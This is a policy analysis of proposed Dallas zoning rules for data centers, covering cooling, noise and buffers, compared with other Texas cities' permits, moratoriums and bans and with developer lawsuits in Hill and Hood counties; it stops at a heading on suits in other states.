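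On these numbers, the standard could save a large amount of water at any big site that would otherwise use evaporative cooling. Its practical effect is less certain because some developers already avoid that method. Core Scientific uses a closed loop in Denton, and QumulusAI, a smaller company there, plans an air-cooled system that needs water only when the air is too dry.

The phrase "closed-loop" could also leave a loophole. The liquid that cools the computers may circulate in a sealed loop but release its heat through an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water. A developer could call that system closed-loop even though the site would use a lot of water. To prevent this, the ordinance could prohibit evaporation in the final stage of cooling or limit the gallons a data center may use per megawatt.

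### More electricity and more fans

Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. Evaporative cooling needs little more than pumps and fans, while a dry system has to push much more air past its radiators and often needs chillers on hot days. The extra demand is greatest on summer afternoons, when air conditioning in homes and offices already strains the Texas grid.

Denton's figures cover only water, so they aren't enough to judge whether saving water is worth the extra electricity. That depends partly on where the electricity comes from and which resource is scarcer locally. Gas, coal and nuclear plants generally use water for cooling, which would cancel some of the saving, while wind and solar farms use very little. A city that runs its own water utility but has no control over the grid has an obvious reason to save water first.

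The cooling standard could make the noise standard harder to meet, since dry systems rely on large banks of fans and chillers, which produce the hum. Developers can buy slower, quieter fans, but these take up more room and cost more. Dallas would do best to have engineers review the noise and cooling plans together.

### Buffers beside homes

Staff recommend a separate buffer rule for data centers on property that abuts a residential zoning district. No figure for the buffer's width has been found. It would need to be much wider than the industrial/research district's existing 30-foot setback to reduce noise much.

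Sound from a small outdoor source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would be about 20 decibels quieter at 300 feet than at 30, and about 14 decibels quieter still at 1,500 feet. Close to a large data center, the reduction would be smaller because the noise comes from fans spread across a whole roof or yard. A buffer of a few hundred feet could still provide a good part of the noise reduction that Fowler-Finn's 1,500 feet would.

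Measuring the full 1,500 feet from the edge of the lot would rule out most sites in a built-up city. A square 40-acre lot, the size of Crow's campus, is about 1,320 feet on each side, so even a building in the exact center would be less than 660 feet from the boundary. Measuring from the equipment to the nearest home would be more practical and would better reflect what people hear.

The word "abuts" normally means two properties share a boundary, so the rule might not protect a house across the street from a data center. It also would not protect people who live in a mixed-use district, unless the ordinance counted the district as residential. This could matter at Market Hall, which is zoned mixed-use. Montgomery County's proposed setbacks would also apply beside schools and public parks, which a rule tied to residential zoning would not cover.

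Buffers can also move the problem to other neighborhoods. Residents of Joppa and of Red Oak, a city south of Dallas, fear that new rules would concentrate data centers in areas that are already heavily industrial, according to The Dallas Focal's *Texas Data Center Rules Could Deepen 'Sacrifice Zones' in Southern Dallas* (2026). How much this happened would depend on where the buffers left land available. Easier rules for brownfield sites could add to the concentration, because contaminated land is often close to neighborhoods that have had factories nearby for decades. Before the council votes, staff could map the remaining eligible land and count the homes near it.

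### What the category cannot control

The City of Fort Worth describes a Texas city's authority as covering zoning, noise, lighting, the terms of its own water service and economic incentives. That authority does not extend to the electric grid, so a data center could meet all of Dallas's zoning standards and still strain the grid or be unable to get electricity.

Governor Abbott's audit order covers all data centers moving through ERCOT's connection process, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Ordinance Amending Ch. 14 Data Centers* (2026). Separately, Hoodline reported that Texas now requires large electricity users to help pay for their grid connections and accept remote cuts to their supply in an emergency.

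ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts in August, over five times the highest demand its grid had ever met. The governor's office estimated that data centers accounted for about 90 percent of new requests. Most of this probably won't be built by 2030, since ERCOT forecasts about 78 gigawatts for data centers that year. Developers often apply for power at several sites before choosing one.

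Local power lines can be the tighter limit. Denton owns its electric utility, and the utility's general manager told the Denton council that any new project above 75 MW would probably exceed the utility's current capacity. Dallas relies on a private company, Oncor, for its power lines, so the Dallas council has less direct knowledge of what they can carry and no authority to refuse a connection.

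The state can cut a data center's grid power in an emergency. The data center can then keep running on its own generators, which neighbors would hear, possibly for hours. City noise rules would still be relevant, but the state handles permits for the generators' exhaust.

Zoning addresses some of these problems better than others. San Antonio Report, a local news site, noted that San Antonio's zoning proposals did not address concerns about water and power use. Dallas staff's proposed cooling standard would at least address water use. The city might achieve more through its water utility, which could set terms of service for existing data centers, whereas a new zoning standard generally applies only to new projects.

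### Jobs and tax revenue

The strongest local argument for data centers is that they bring in money and construction work without adding much traffic or many residents who need services. In San Antonio, Jeremy Barnes, a member of the electricians' union IBEW, told officials that data center jobs had helped apprentices become full-time electricians. Misty Spears, a Republican council member there, said the industry "greatly supports" commercial construction, from general contractors to skilled trades.

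These benefits are real, but most of the work ends when the building opens. Electricians have steady jobs only if developers keep starting new projects or upgrading old ones. A city may offer that for years if it has many data centers planned, but not if it has only one or two.

Denton has published unusually detailed figures on what its two data centers pay the city:

| Revenue to the City of Denton | Amount |
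|---|---|
| Franchise fees tied to electricity use | More than $8.8 million |
| Leases of land | More than $2 million |
| Property taxes | About $780,000 |
| Sales taxes | About $475,000 |

The total is about $12 million, though KERA News does not say what period it covers. City staff also put the combined property taxes paid to the city, the school district and the county at more than $3.1 million. If that sum includes the city's $780,000, about three-quarters of the property tax went to the school district and the county.

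Nearly three-quarters of Denton's own revenue came from fees that rise with electricity use. The city therefore earns more as its data centers put more load on the power system, which city staff say is already at or near capacity. A council that relies on this money may find it harder to limit the industry.

Dallas should not expect the same mix of revenue. Both Denton data centers lease public land, while the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists the Equinix project as being on private land, so the city would collect no rent. Dallas also doesn't own its electric utility, and its franchise fees may differ. Property taxes could matter more. Denton's staff expect servers and other hardware to become a major new source of revenue in the 2026-27 fiscal year, and a Dallas data center would also hold a lot of this equipment. But the equipment's taxable value falls as it ages, and a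 tax abatement could reduce what the city receives.

Denton's property tax revenue so far is small compared with the "billion-dollar investment" that a utility official described in 2024, when Core Scientific moved into AI computing. Announced investment is a poor guide to a city's early tax receipts. The Dallas council could ask for a year-by-year estimate of each project's tax revenue that accounts for any tax breaks.

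Developers also want rules they can plan around. Chernicoff (2026) suggested in *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* that Fort Worth's proposed standards on setbacks, noise, cooling and power could make it possible to measure how well a project fits its community. A developer can design a building to meet a written noise limit but cannot know how a council will vote on an SUP. The Dallas approach could therefore suit large companies fairly well, as long as the buffers leave them enough land.

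The noise studies would cost very little compared with a building like Equinix's. Low-water cooling would cost more, mainly for equipment and electricity, but companies in Denton have accepted it. A wide buffer is the standard most likely to stop a project, because a developer with a small city lot cannot make room for it by spending more.

### A new building the size of Equinix's

At 372,517 square feet, the Equinix building falls in the class from 50,000 to 500,000 square feet.

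The standards for a new building of that size would depend on how staff treated infill and brownfield projects in this class. If staff left these projects allowed by right with no added standards, the developer would face much the same rules as today. Otherwise, the developer would have to install closed-loop or water-free cooling and carry out a 72-hour noise study before building. A study after construction would have to show that the data center met the city's noise regulations. With twenty generators on the site, the result could depend heavily on whether any were running during that study. The residential rule would apply only if the property abutted a residential district.

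None of the reported standards would limit the building's electricity use. The Equinix project will probably avoid the new rules, because the city was already reviewing its permit applications in late 2025.

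## How other Texas cities control data centers

Several Texas cities changed their data center rules in 2026, and most went further than Dallas staff now propose. San Antonio and Lewisville require a council vote on every new data center. Denton has paused new projects for 90 days, and Fort Worth is working toward a similar pause. Austin has adopted a standard that could lead to a ban on large sites. San Marcos has prohibited data centers in every zoning district (KSAT, *San Marcos City Council votes to prohibit data centers citywide*, 2026).

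Few local governments in North Texas had clear rules for data centers when the year began. In March, the North Central Texas Council of Governments (NCTCOG), a voluntary association of 238 local governments around Dallas and Fort Worth, surveyed local officials. Sixteen percent said their city or county had clear policies for evaluating data center proposals, and 72 percent disagreed, according to NCTCOG's *North Texas Data Center Growth Outpacing Local Infrastructure and Policy Readiness* (2026).

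The survey is only a rough guide because just 31 cities and counties responded, and NCTCOG did not weight the sample to represent the region. Some of them must have skipped this question, since no whole number out of 31 gives 72 percent. Both percentages are consistent with 25 answers, which would mean that four governments had clear policies and 18 did not. The share with policies is probably higher now, because Lewisville and Denton acted after March.

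NCTCOG presented the results as a call for clear standards and better planning, not for a halt. However, 60 percent of respondents said the benefits of data centers do not outweigh the drawbacks. Another 36 percent said it depends on the conditions attached, and 4 percent gave an unqualified yes.

### San Antonio's council vote on every project

On October 29, 2026, the San Antonio City Council voted 9-2 to require city approval for every future data center, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio City Council pulls the plug on by-right data centers* (2026). Developers must get the council's permission before construction starts (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*). *All data centers built in San Antonio now must receive City Council* (Koithan, 2026) reported that the council also limited where and how companies can build, and called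 these the city's first significant restrictions on data centers.

San Antonio's old rule was at least as permissive as the one in Dallas. In March, the city's development services director, Amin Tohmaz, told the council that data centers could go in almost every zoning category except residential, according to KSAT's *San Antonio City Council looks to zoning to manage data center growth* (2026).

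San Antonio's change took about a year. Council member Ric Galvan asked for a policy discussion in October 2025, and city staff then held four public meetings, according to the City of San Antonio's *Data Centers UDC Amendments*. The proposal was due to go to the Zoning Commission only nine days before the council's vote. If Dallas also took a year from its August memo, it would have new rules in August 2027.

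Much of the argument in August was about how close data centers could be to neighborhoods. The draft rules then included a 500-foot setback, which Deedee Belmares of the advocacy group Public Citizen called "my biggest concern". She told San Antonio Report that she wanted to know more about noise, light, heat and air pollution before the city decided on a distance. A council that votes on each project can ask for more distance at a difficult site, so it depends less on getting the standard setback right.

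Galvan and two colleagues, Ivalis Meza Gonzalez and Teri Castillo, also signed a memo calling for a temporary moratorium, which the council discussed on August 25, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026). Tohmaz told the council that the required notice, hearings and readings would push the final vote to late December or early January, Deceleration reported in *Data center moratorium proposal squeaks forward in San Antonio*. The council did not adopt a moratorium, which looks sensible in hindsight because the permanent rule passed about two months before a pause could have begun.

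The new rule covers future projects, so it doesn't affect the existing data centers, of which the San Antonio Current counted at least 23. It is less certain whether the rule covers projects that had started the approval process by October. In August, GEAA and Public Citizen (2026), an aquifer protection group and a consumer group, asked the city to stop approving plats (maps that divide land into lots) until the new rules took effect. They also asked the city's water and electric utilities to stop signing service agreements. They feared that an approved plat or a signed agreement would let a developer build under the old rules. It isn't clear whether the city or the utilities agreed to stop.

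### Lewisville and Irving

Lewisville, a suburb north of Dallas, had nearly the same problem as Dallas. Its code classed data centers as warehouses, so developers could build them by right in industrial areas. On June 15, the Lewisville city council adopted a definition of data centers and required a special use permit for each one, according to The Cross Timbers Gazette's *Lewisville approves stricter regulations on data center applications* (2026). Developers can apply for one only in those industrial areas.

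Each application now requires two public hearings, first before the Planning and Zoning Commission and then before the city council. The council can attach conditions or reject a project that does not meet the city's "compatibility criteria". City officials said residents had no such protection before.

Lewisville proposed the ordinance in May and adopted it in June, far faster than San Antonio. A short ordinance that requires a permit for one use previously allowed by right leaves most of the hard questions until the council reviews a specific project. Dallas staff have to settle many of those questions in advance because their draft relies on written standards.

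Lewisville has two data centers. The older and larger one uses more than 40 million gallons of water a year, and the newer one voluntarily recycles some of its water. The permit rule applies to new data centers, so it gives the city no obvious way to make the older site recycle water too.

Irving, which borders Dallas, has also ended by-right approval of data centers. According to KERA News, Denton's planning staff told their city council that Irving allows data centers only with a conditional-use permit.

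### Fort Worth's rejected standards

Fort Worth started with an approach much like the one in the Dallas draft. On June 2, its staff proposed written standards for data centers and would have allowed them only in industrial districts. KERA News' *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* described the main requirements:

- at least 250 feet between a data center and homes
- at least 300 feet between standby generators and homes
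- acoustic barriers around rooftop cooling equipment, between 1 and 1.5 times the equipment's height
- fences, evergreen trees and a 50-foot landscaped strip beside neighboring homes

Fort Worth's existing rules, which treat data centers like other industrial buildings, require much less. Side and rear setbacks are 50 feet next to one- and two-family homes and as little as 5 feet next to other housing. According to the City of Fort Worth, industrial districts are also exempt from the city's maximum sound levels, so there would be no limit to compare a noise study's results with.

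On July 8, the Zoning Commission voted 7-4 to recommend denial. Several commissioners wanted stricter rules, more detail or more time, but they did not object to regulation itself. Matt McCoy called the proposal "insufficient at this time". Charles Edmonds said data centers are "not one size fits all" and asked staff to look at how noise varies with size. The size classes in the Dallas draft are one response to that complaint.

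Commissioners were also confused about cryptocurrency mining. The staff presentation described a ban on data centers used primarily for mining, while the ordinance text prohibited mining in nonresidential areas. Staff and a city attorney then explained that they meant to ban mining entirely. Dallas staff also want to keep mining out of the new category, so they will need to settle the wording of that exclusion before the plan commission sees it.

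Residents also disagreed with staff about location. Lydia Faith, of the advocacy group Tarrant4Change, asked the commission to limit data centers to heavy industrial zones and said that the city's historically Black and Hispanic neighborhoods already had too many industrial sites. These two concerns can conflict, as they do in Joppa and Red Oak.

### Fort Worth's path to a moratorium

The day after the commission's vote, a majority of the Fort Worth council called for a moratorium, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. On August 11, the same day as the Dallas memo, the council voted unanimously to begin the moratorium process, Lopez (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium takes first steps*.

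That vote did not start the pause, because state law first requires further notices, hearings and readings. The council held the first hearing on November 10. The City of Fort Worth's page lists a second hearing for January 12, 2027 and a final vote for February 23, although it gives February 16 elsewhere. The final vote needs a supermajority. If it passes on February 23, the pause will last until May 24, and the council could extend it once, to August 22. The city could not then impose another data center moratorium for two years.

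The wait from August 11 to February 23 is 196 days, more than twice as long as the initial pause. Developers can keep filing in the meantime, and the moratorium would not apply to approved projects, projects with vested rights or projects with zoning applications already submitted. Fort Worth has one data center under construction and four proposed inside the city, and any of those four whose developers file in time would be exempt. Two others are proposed outside the city limits.

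Also on August 11, the Fort Worth City Council adopted a water utility policy that requires closed-loop cooling in all new data centers in the utility's service area. They must also get wastewater permits, which can require companies to disclose the chemicals they use and let inspectors in. The council didn't need a zoning amendment, so the cooling rule was in place while the zoning standards were still under study.

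The city estimates that a data center on 100 acres uses 300,000 to 1 million gallons of water a month with closed-loop cooling and 4 million to 6 million with evaporative cooling, so a cooling rule could make a large difference. A neighborhood of single-family houses on the same acreage uses about 2 million. The closed-loop estimate is at least 3.6 million gallons a year, many times the 60,000 to 100,000 that Denton staff gave. Denton may have counted only the water that tops up the loop, or the two cities may have assumed data centers of very different sizes. Dallas would be unwise to rely on the lower figure without checking it.

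### The Fort Worth study commission

The council also created a Data Center and Infrastructure Commission to study the issue. Its 11 voting members included an executive of the data center company QTS, a Sierra Club member and community organizers. The commission met six times in September and October and reported to the council on November 10 with 19 recommendations. Eight continue existing city practice, five build on the June proposals and six are new.

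The commission recommended 350 feet between data centers and homes or other sensitive sites, with more for taller buildings. A small outdoor noise source would be only about 3 decibels quieter at that distance than at staff's 250 feet, and about 6 decibels quieter at the 500 feet in San Antonio's draft. The commission's other noise recommendations may matter more. It wants separate rules for measuring and enforcing data center noise, and a pilot study of low-frequency noise at the city's existing sites. Dallas could use the results for its own noise standard.

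The commission was more precise about cooling than the Dallas draft appears to be. Its wording closes the cooling-tower loophole by calling for "non-evaporative, closed-loop technology" and allowing evaporation only as a supplement, using water stored on the site.

The recommendations are not binding, and the council would have to adopt any changes to the zoning or noise rules separately. The Texas Legislature may also take up data centers in 2027, which could force the city to revise whatever it adopts.

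### Denton's 90-day pause

Denton's council was initially more divided than Fort Worth's, voting 4-3 in August to have staff pursue a moratorium and code amendments at the same time. The amendments would require a specific-use permit for every data center, limit the districts where companies can apply for one, and require closed-loop or free-air cooling.

The three dissenters, Suzi Rumohr, Joe Holland and Jill Jester, wanted only the amendments. KERA News reported that one of their reasons was that the amendments could take effect in late October, before a moratorium started. Mayor Pro Tem Nick Stevens, who first proposed the moratorium, argued that the council could work on permanent rules during the pause.

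Denton's council held the first moratorium hearing on September 22. By then Core Scientific was interested in more land, according to *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium* (McPhate, 2026). The moratorium required a supermajority, and four of seven votes would not have been enough, so supporters needed to win over at least one of the three dissenters. The council approved the moratorium 6-0 on December 1. Unless the council's membership had changed, at least two of the dissenters voted for it.

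The council justified the pause by citing a shortage of water, electricity and other resources, according to a KERA story reprinted in the Isom's Morning Coffee newsletter *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26* (2026). The moratorium covers the city, its water and wastewater service areas, and the territory of its electric utility. The council can renew it in March for another 90 days, after a public hearing. If it does, state law will bar another data center moratorium for two years.

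The moratorium does not affect the two data centers that an earlier council approved. Core Scientific's data center can use up to 391 MW, and QumulusAI's can use up to 20 MW. In August, the head of the city's electric utility said other companies had shown interest but there was "nothing in the queue". The moratorium may so far have stopped few projects, though it could delay an expansion by Core Scientific.

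The dissenters' forecast about the code amendments may have been too optimistic. FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* (2026) reports that the Denton council still wanted time to establish "proper regulations" when it approved the moratorium. That suggests at least some of the permanent rules were unfinished more than a month after their target date.

According to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026), Governor Abbott's statewide pause expired in November, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa plans a new one in January. Denton's pause may matter more while no statewide pause is in effect.

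Harlingen, near the Mexican border, adopted a 120-day data center moratorium in May with one dissenting vote, as The Real Deal reported in *Harlingen city officials approve 120 day data center moratorium* (2026). Fort Worth and Denton describe shorter initial moratoriums of 90 days.

### Austin's "no negative impact" standard

Austin had no land use category for data centers in August, which limited the city's authority over them. It also had few large data centers. *Austin races to regulate AI data centers* (Stark, 2026) reports that Austin Energy, the city's electric utility, supplied ten data centers that each needed between 1 and 20 MW.

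Austin council member Ryan Alter, one of five members who pursued new rules, wanted zoning that would require every data center to get permission. He said a project would have to meet "a very high bar" to win his vote. His colleague Vanessa Fuentes supported a moratorium until the rules were ready. Navid Saleh, an environmental engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, warned against blocking data centers altogether while researchers develop cooling systems that use less water.

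On August 27, the Austin City Council passed a resolution to write new data center regulations. *The Austin Chronicle* had described the plan that day under the headline *Council Begins Process of Banning Large-Scale Data Centers* (Bingamon, 2026). Mayor Kirk Watson added a requirement that staff tell the council about any request for more than 20 MW of power or 85 million gallons of water a year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers*. Staff recommended that the city not offer data centers incentives.

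The two thresholds apply to projects of similar size. A data center of about 24 MW that removed all its heat by evaporation would use 85 million gallons of water a year. The power threshold also applies to large sites that use little water.

On December 3, the Austin City Council approved regulations for large data centers with a "no negative impact" standard, KWBU reported in *Austin approves regulations for large-scale data centers, sets 'no negative impact' standard* (2026). This was the first phase of the ordinance, which Public Citizen had expected in December. The new laws define data centers and could be a step toward banning them in the city.

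The standard's strictness will depend on how the city applies it. Every large data center uses electricity and makes some noise, so a literal reading would rule out nearly all of them. A looser reading might let developers offset the harm, for example by paying for grid upgrades. Until the city clarifies what the phrase means, developers will have difficulty planning for it.

The rules came too late for at least one neighborhood in northwest Austin. KWBU reported that Linda Bailey, a resident who had failed to stop a large data center there, came to the meeting to ask for stricter treatment of future ones.

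### What Dallas could have chosen

A moratorium would not have helped Dallas quickly. Fort Worth began the process of adopting one on the day of the Dallas memo and cannot pause any projects before February 2027. Denton began at about the same time and needed almost four months to complete the process. Austin took less time, a little over three months, to write permanent rules.

Dallas could have proposed a permit requirement, as Lewisville did, and added the standards later. That would have come closer to what Chad West said he wanted. It would also have given the council a vote on every small data center, unless the city exempted them by size.

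The city council of San Angelo, in West Texas, adopted water rules for data centers in June and then prepared to negotiate with two developers over a campus on city-owned land, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *San Angelo City Council Adopts Water Use Regulations for Data Centers* (2026). Because the city owns the site, it can also put its demands in the contract. Dallas does not have that option for projects on private land, such as the Equinix building.

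| City | Who decides on a new project | Standard | Duration | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | City council | Case-by-case approval, with limits on location and design | No end date | Rule covers future data centers |
| Lewisville | City council, after two hearings | Compatibility criteria and any conditions the council sets | No end date | Rule covers new data centers |
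| Fort Worth | City staff, where zoning allows the use | Industrial zoning rules and closed-loop cooling | Possible 90-day pause from February 2027, renewable once | Pause would exempt approved projects, vested projects and filed zoning applications |
| Denton | No new projects during the pause | Temporary halt while the city updates its rules | 90 days from December 1, renewable once | Two approved data centers continue |
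| Austin | Unclear | "No negative impact" for large data centers | No end date | Unclear |
| Dallas (staff draft) | City staff; no council vote reported | Noise studies, low-water cooling and buffers, depending on size and site | No end date if adopted | Projects with earlier permit filings may keep the old rules |

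## The developers' lawsuits against bans and moratoriums

By late August 2026, data center developers and a cryptocurrency miner had filed at least six lawsuits against local governments in Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and Michigan. None of the six challenges the Dallas proposal, but the headline on Ruby's August article about the five-signature memo contrasted Dallas's wish for more control with the legal challenges to bans elsewhere.

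No known court decision has struck down a data center ban or moratorium. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium before a judge ruled on it. A judge dismissed one of the two suits against Hood County, Texas, and the developers appealed.

### Hill County's moratorium

Hill County is a rural county south of Fort Worth. Like other Texas counties, it has a governing body called a commissioners court, which sets county policy and does not try cases like these. An elected official called the county judge leads the court.

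On May 12, 2026, the Hill County commissioners court voted 3-2 to halt new data center and energy storage projects on land outside any city for up to a year. It appears to have been the first data center moratorium in Texas. Several builders had approached the county in the preceding weeks, and Commissioner Jim Holcomb feared for the water supply and residents' quality of life, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

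RCM Hill, a company planning a 1,235 MW data center in the county, demanded a repeal the next day. When the county did not act, the company sued on May 27 in the Waco division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. The defendants were the county and the three officials who had voted for the moratorium: Holcomb, Commissioner Larry Crumpton and County Judge Shane Brassell.

The officials had given the company some of its best evidence. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), Brassell said "it's illegal" at the hearing before voting yes, and Holcomb said "it's against the law". The county attorney, David Holmes, told the commissioners that he did not believe they had the authority to pass the measure, however they worded it. These quotations come from the company's account of a recording, but they would have been awkward for the county at trial.

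RCM Hill had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months and held contracts to buy more than 800 acres from four landowners for over $80 million. It asked the court to declare the moratorium void, block its enforcement, and award compensation, damages and attorneys' fees. It also sought damages from the three officials personally, but conceded that legislative immunity might protect them.

The company estimated the county's potential liability at more than $100 million, over 100 times what the company had spent. Most of that estimate was presumably the expected value of a project the company had not started building.

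### The grid deadline behind the suit

A one-year pause mattered so much to RCM Hill because of a deadline at ERCOT, the grid operator. ERCOT was preparing a one-time study, called Batch Zero, to allocate grid capacity to large new electricity customers. To qualify, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval its site required, or that the site required none.

Before the moratorium, the company could easily make that statement because Brassell had signed a letter confirming that the county was "not under a zoning plan" and did not require building permits. The moratorium let commissioners grant waivers at their discretion, so the company argued that it now needed an approval it did not have.

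The company had until July 10 to provide the attestation and until July 24 to post a deposit of $61.75 million, or $50,000 per megawatt. Missing Batch Zero would delay the project by a year or more, and the company said investors and prospective tenants had already backed away.

If ERCOT keeps its rule for later studies, a developer in a city where the council votes on each project, such as San Antonio or Lewisville, would need council approval before it could make the attestation. A developer with by-right zoning would not have to wait for a vote.

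### The repeal and the settlement

On June 4, 23 days after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal it, according to Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). They replaced it with a checklist for developers. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* that the new policies require more transparency from large projects.

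Brassell told the Texas Tribune's Goldenstein that the checklist drew its authority from several state statutes and had a firmer legal basis. He still called the moratorium a success because some "less desirable" projects had left and the county had gained time to learn about others. *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that Chip Joslin, a commissioner in nearby Somervell County, agreed that the pause had gotten developers to negotiate.

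The repeal came more than a month before the July 10 deadline, but RCM Hill did not drop the case at once. On June 9, Holmes said the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but the company had given no sign of agreeing to one, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company had anticipated a repeal, arguing in its complaint that a government must pay for a temporary taking of property even if it later withdraws the rule.

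RCM Hill withdrew the suit that summer after the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorneys' fees, about 0.1% of the liability the company had threatened. Brassell said the money would come from a contingency fund, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* reported in August that the case had ended after the repeal but did not mention the payment.

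The case settled before a judge decided the main legal question, whether a Texas county can impose a data center moratorium. The settlement still discouraged other counties. Robert Paterson, who specializes in land use at the University of Texas at Austin, told Arauz Peña in June that nobody else would try a moratorium after seeing what happened to Hill County. His prediction did not hold for cities, since Denton and Fort Worth both began the process of adopting moratoriums within two months. Hays County, however, adopted only a nonbinding resolution.

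### Hood County and the Fort Spunky plan

Hood County, which has about 62,000 people and is about an hour southwest of Fort Worth, had eight proposed data centers covering more than 7,600 acres by June. It never adopted a moratorium. Commissioners rejected a six-month moratorium 3-2 in February 2026 after State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, asked the Texas attorney general to investigate counties that sought one. The Texas Tribune reported that his letter threatened legal action. A second vote later that month failed by the same margin.

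A 1999 state law lets the county protect the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury, a power most Texas counties lack. The county uses it to require concept plans from developers. In March, the commissioners tightened the requirements sharply, cutting the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures could cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. Matt Long, who helped write the rules as a member of a county advisory commission, told The Texas Tribune that the aim was to make them strict "so none of them come".

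The first lawsuit concerned Fort Spunky, a campus planned by the developer Pacifico Energy. The commissioners had approved its concept plan, but on February 18 the local water utility's board unanimously refused to supply the site, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* (2026). The commissioners then voted 3-2 to revoke their approval. Texas Scorecard put the site at more than 560 acres and The Texas Tribune put it at 862. If the site is 862 acres, the new coverage limit would have cut the area Pacifico could build on from 431 acres to about 86.

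Pacifico sued about three weeks later. It argued that the county had no legal power to reject the project over water and called the decision "unlawful and premature". The company asked the court to block the county's actions and award at least $250,000. The suit was pending in early June, and no later ruling has turned up.

Pacifico's complaint about shifting rules has some merit, because the commissioners approved the plan before revoking it. But the project would have needed up to 20,000 gallons of water a day, and the refusal left it without a confirmed supply. Whether that justified the revocation depends on how much authority the 1999 law gives the county.

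### The claim of automatic approval

The second Hood County suit came from National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, the developers of the Project Red and Project Yellow campuses. Together the campuses would cover 677 acres beside existing power plants. Commissioners twice postponed votes on the campuses, demanding more information and compliance with the new rules.

The companies argued that state law gave the county 30 days to act on development plans, and that their plans were automatically approved when it missed the deadline. The county replied that the deadline covers only the documents listed in the statute, such as preliminary plats, site plans and general plans, and that a concept plan is not one of them.

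In July, State District Judge Bryan Bufkin agreed with the county and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the companies cannot file the same suit again. The order reinforced the county's authority to review large industrial projects, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

That reading probably overstates the ruling's significance. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* described the decision as mainly about procedure and statutory wording, with no broad precedent for county power. Texas Policy Research is an advocacy group that opposes new data center regulation, but its description fits the argument the judge accepted. The ruling freed the county from a deadline but did not establish that the county could reject either project.

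The companies appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals, and no decision has been found. They have an arguable case because the statutory list also includes a "land development application", which could plausibly describe a concept plan.

The companies also said in the lawsuit that the two projects would create 60,000 jobs and bring the county $3 billion in additional tax revenue. The jobs figure is nearly equal to the county's population. Another data center plan in the county projected 220 permanent workers after a peak of 2,000 during construction, so 60,000 isn't a credible count of lasting local jobs.

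### A threat that worked without a lawsuit

Ryan Hughes, whose company Sailfish Investors is developing the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle campus, got what he wanted from Hood County without suing. The commissioners approved his concept plan in January on condition that he supply more detail later. In April he wrote to them that the county had no power to require a concept plan. He told The Texas Tribune that "political opposition to data centers does not create new county powers."

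Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* that the commissioners approved Comanche Circle 3-1 in June with no conditions. The county attorney, Matthew Mills, told Arauz Peña that the county had to "pick our battles". The county was already defending two lawsuits by then, and the threat of a third seems to have affected the outcome more than either of them.

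### The San Marcos ban

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, went further than either county. On June 16, its council voted 4-3 to define data centers in the city's development code and bar them from every zoning district. Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* that council members cited the strain on local water and energy.

Council member Amanda Rodriguez first proposed the ban in March, but her colleagues rejected it as too restrictive. The proposal came back after Lorenzo Gonzalez, who had voted against it, asked the council to reconsider. He said the benefits developers promised "remained speculative".

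No developer appears to have sued San Marcos. One likely reason is that nobody had proposed a data center inside the city when the council voted. The developer Highlander SM One had wanted to build on 200 acres outside the city limits, but the council refused to annex the land. A company without a site in San Marcos would have trouble showing that the ban had harmed it.

Bettencourt told Ma in July that he planned to challenge the ban and that the state would make the city reverse it if a developer did not sue first. He relied on two state laws:

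- House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, restricts city moratoriums on property development. Bettencourt said it limits them to 180 days and applies to what he called a "de facto ban".
- A 2023 law that opponents call the "Death Star" law restricts cities from adopting rules that contradict state law.

Land use experts told Ma that House Bill 2559 would not apply, because San Marcos had changed its zoning rather than issuing a moratorium. That reading is plausible, but it would oddly allow a city to exclude data centers permanently while barring it from pausing them for seven months. Legislators may find that hard to defend when they meet in 2027.

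The 2023 law is the bigger risk for San Marcos because its reach remains unclear. Paterson thought courts could "theoretically" uphold the ban if it matched the city's comprehensive plan, which sets out its long-term policy on growth. He also said the 2023 law had removed some of the authority a city would use to defend such a ban. Bettencourt said no court had ever upheld a ban on any type of development.

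Other cities have tried to get much of the effect of a ban with less legal risk. Lockhart confined data centers to heavy industrial zoning, which exists in two parts of the city. Kerrville restricted their locations and required developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use. Lockhart council member Taylor Burge said cities like hers worried that they could not afford to defend an outright ban.

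Burge also told Ma that she hoped a special use permit would have the same effect as a ban. A developer could cite statements like hers and Long's in Hood County to argue that a city or county wrote its standards to exclude an industry rather than to control its effects.

### Suits in Georgia, Michigan and Tennessee

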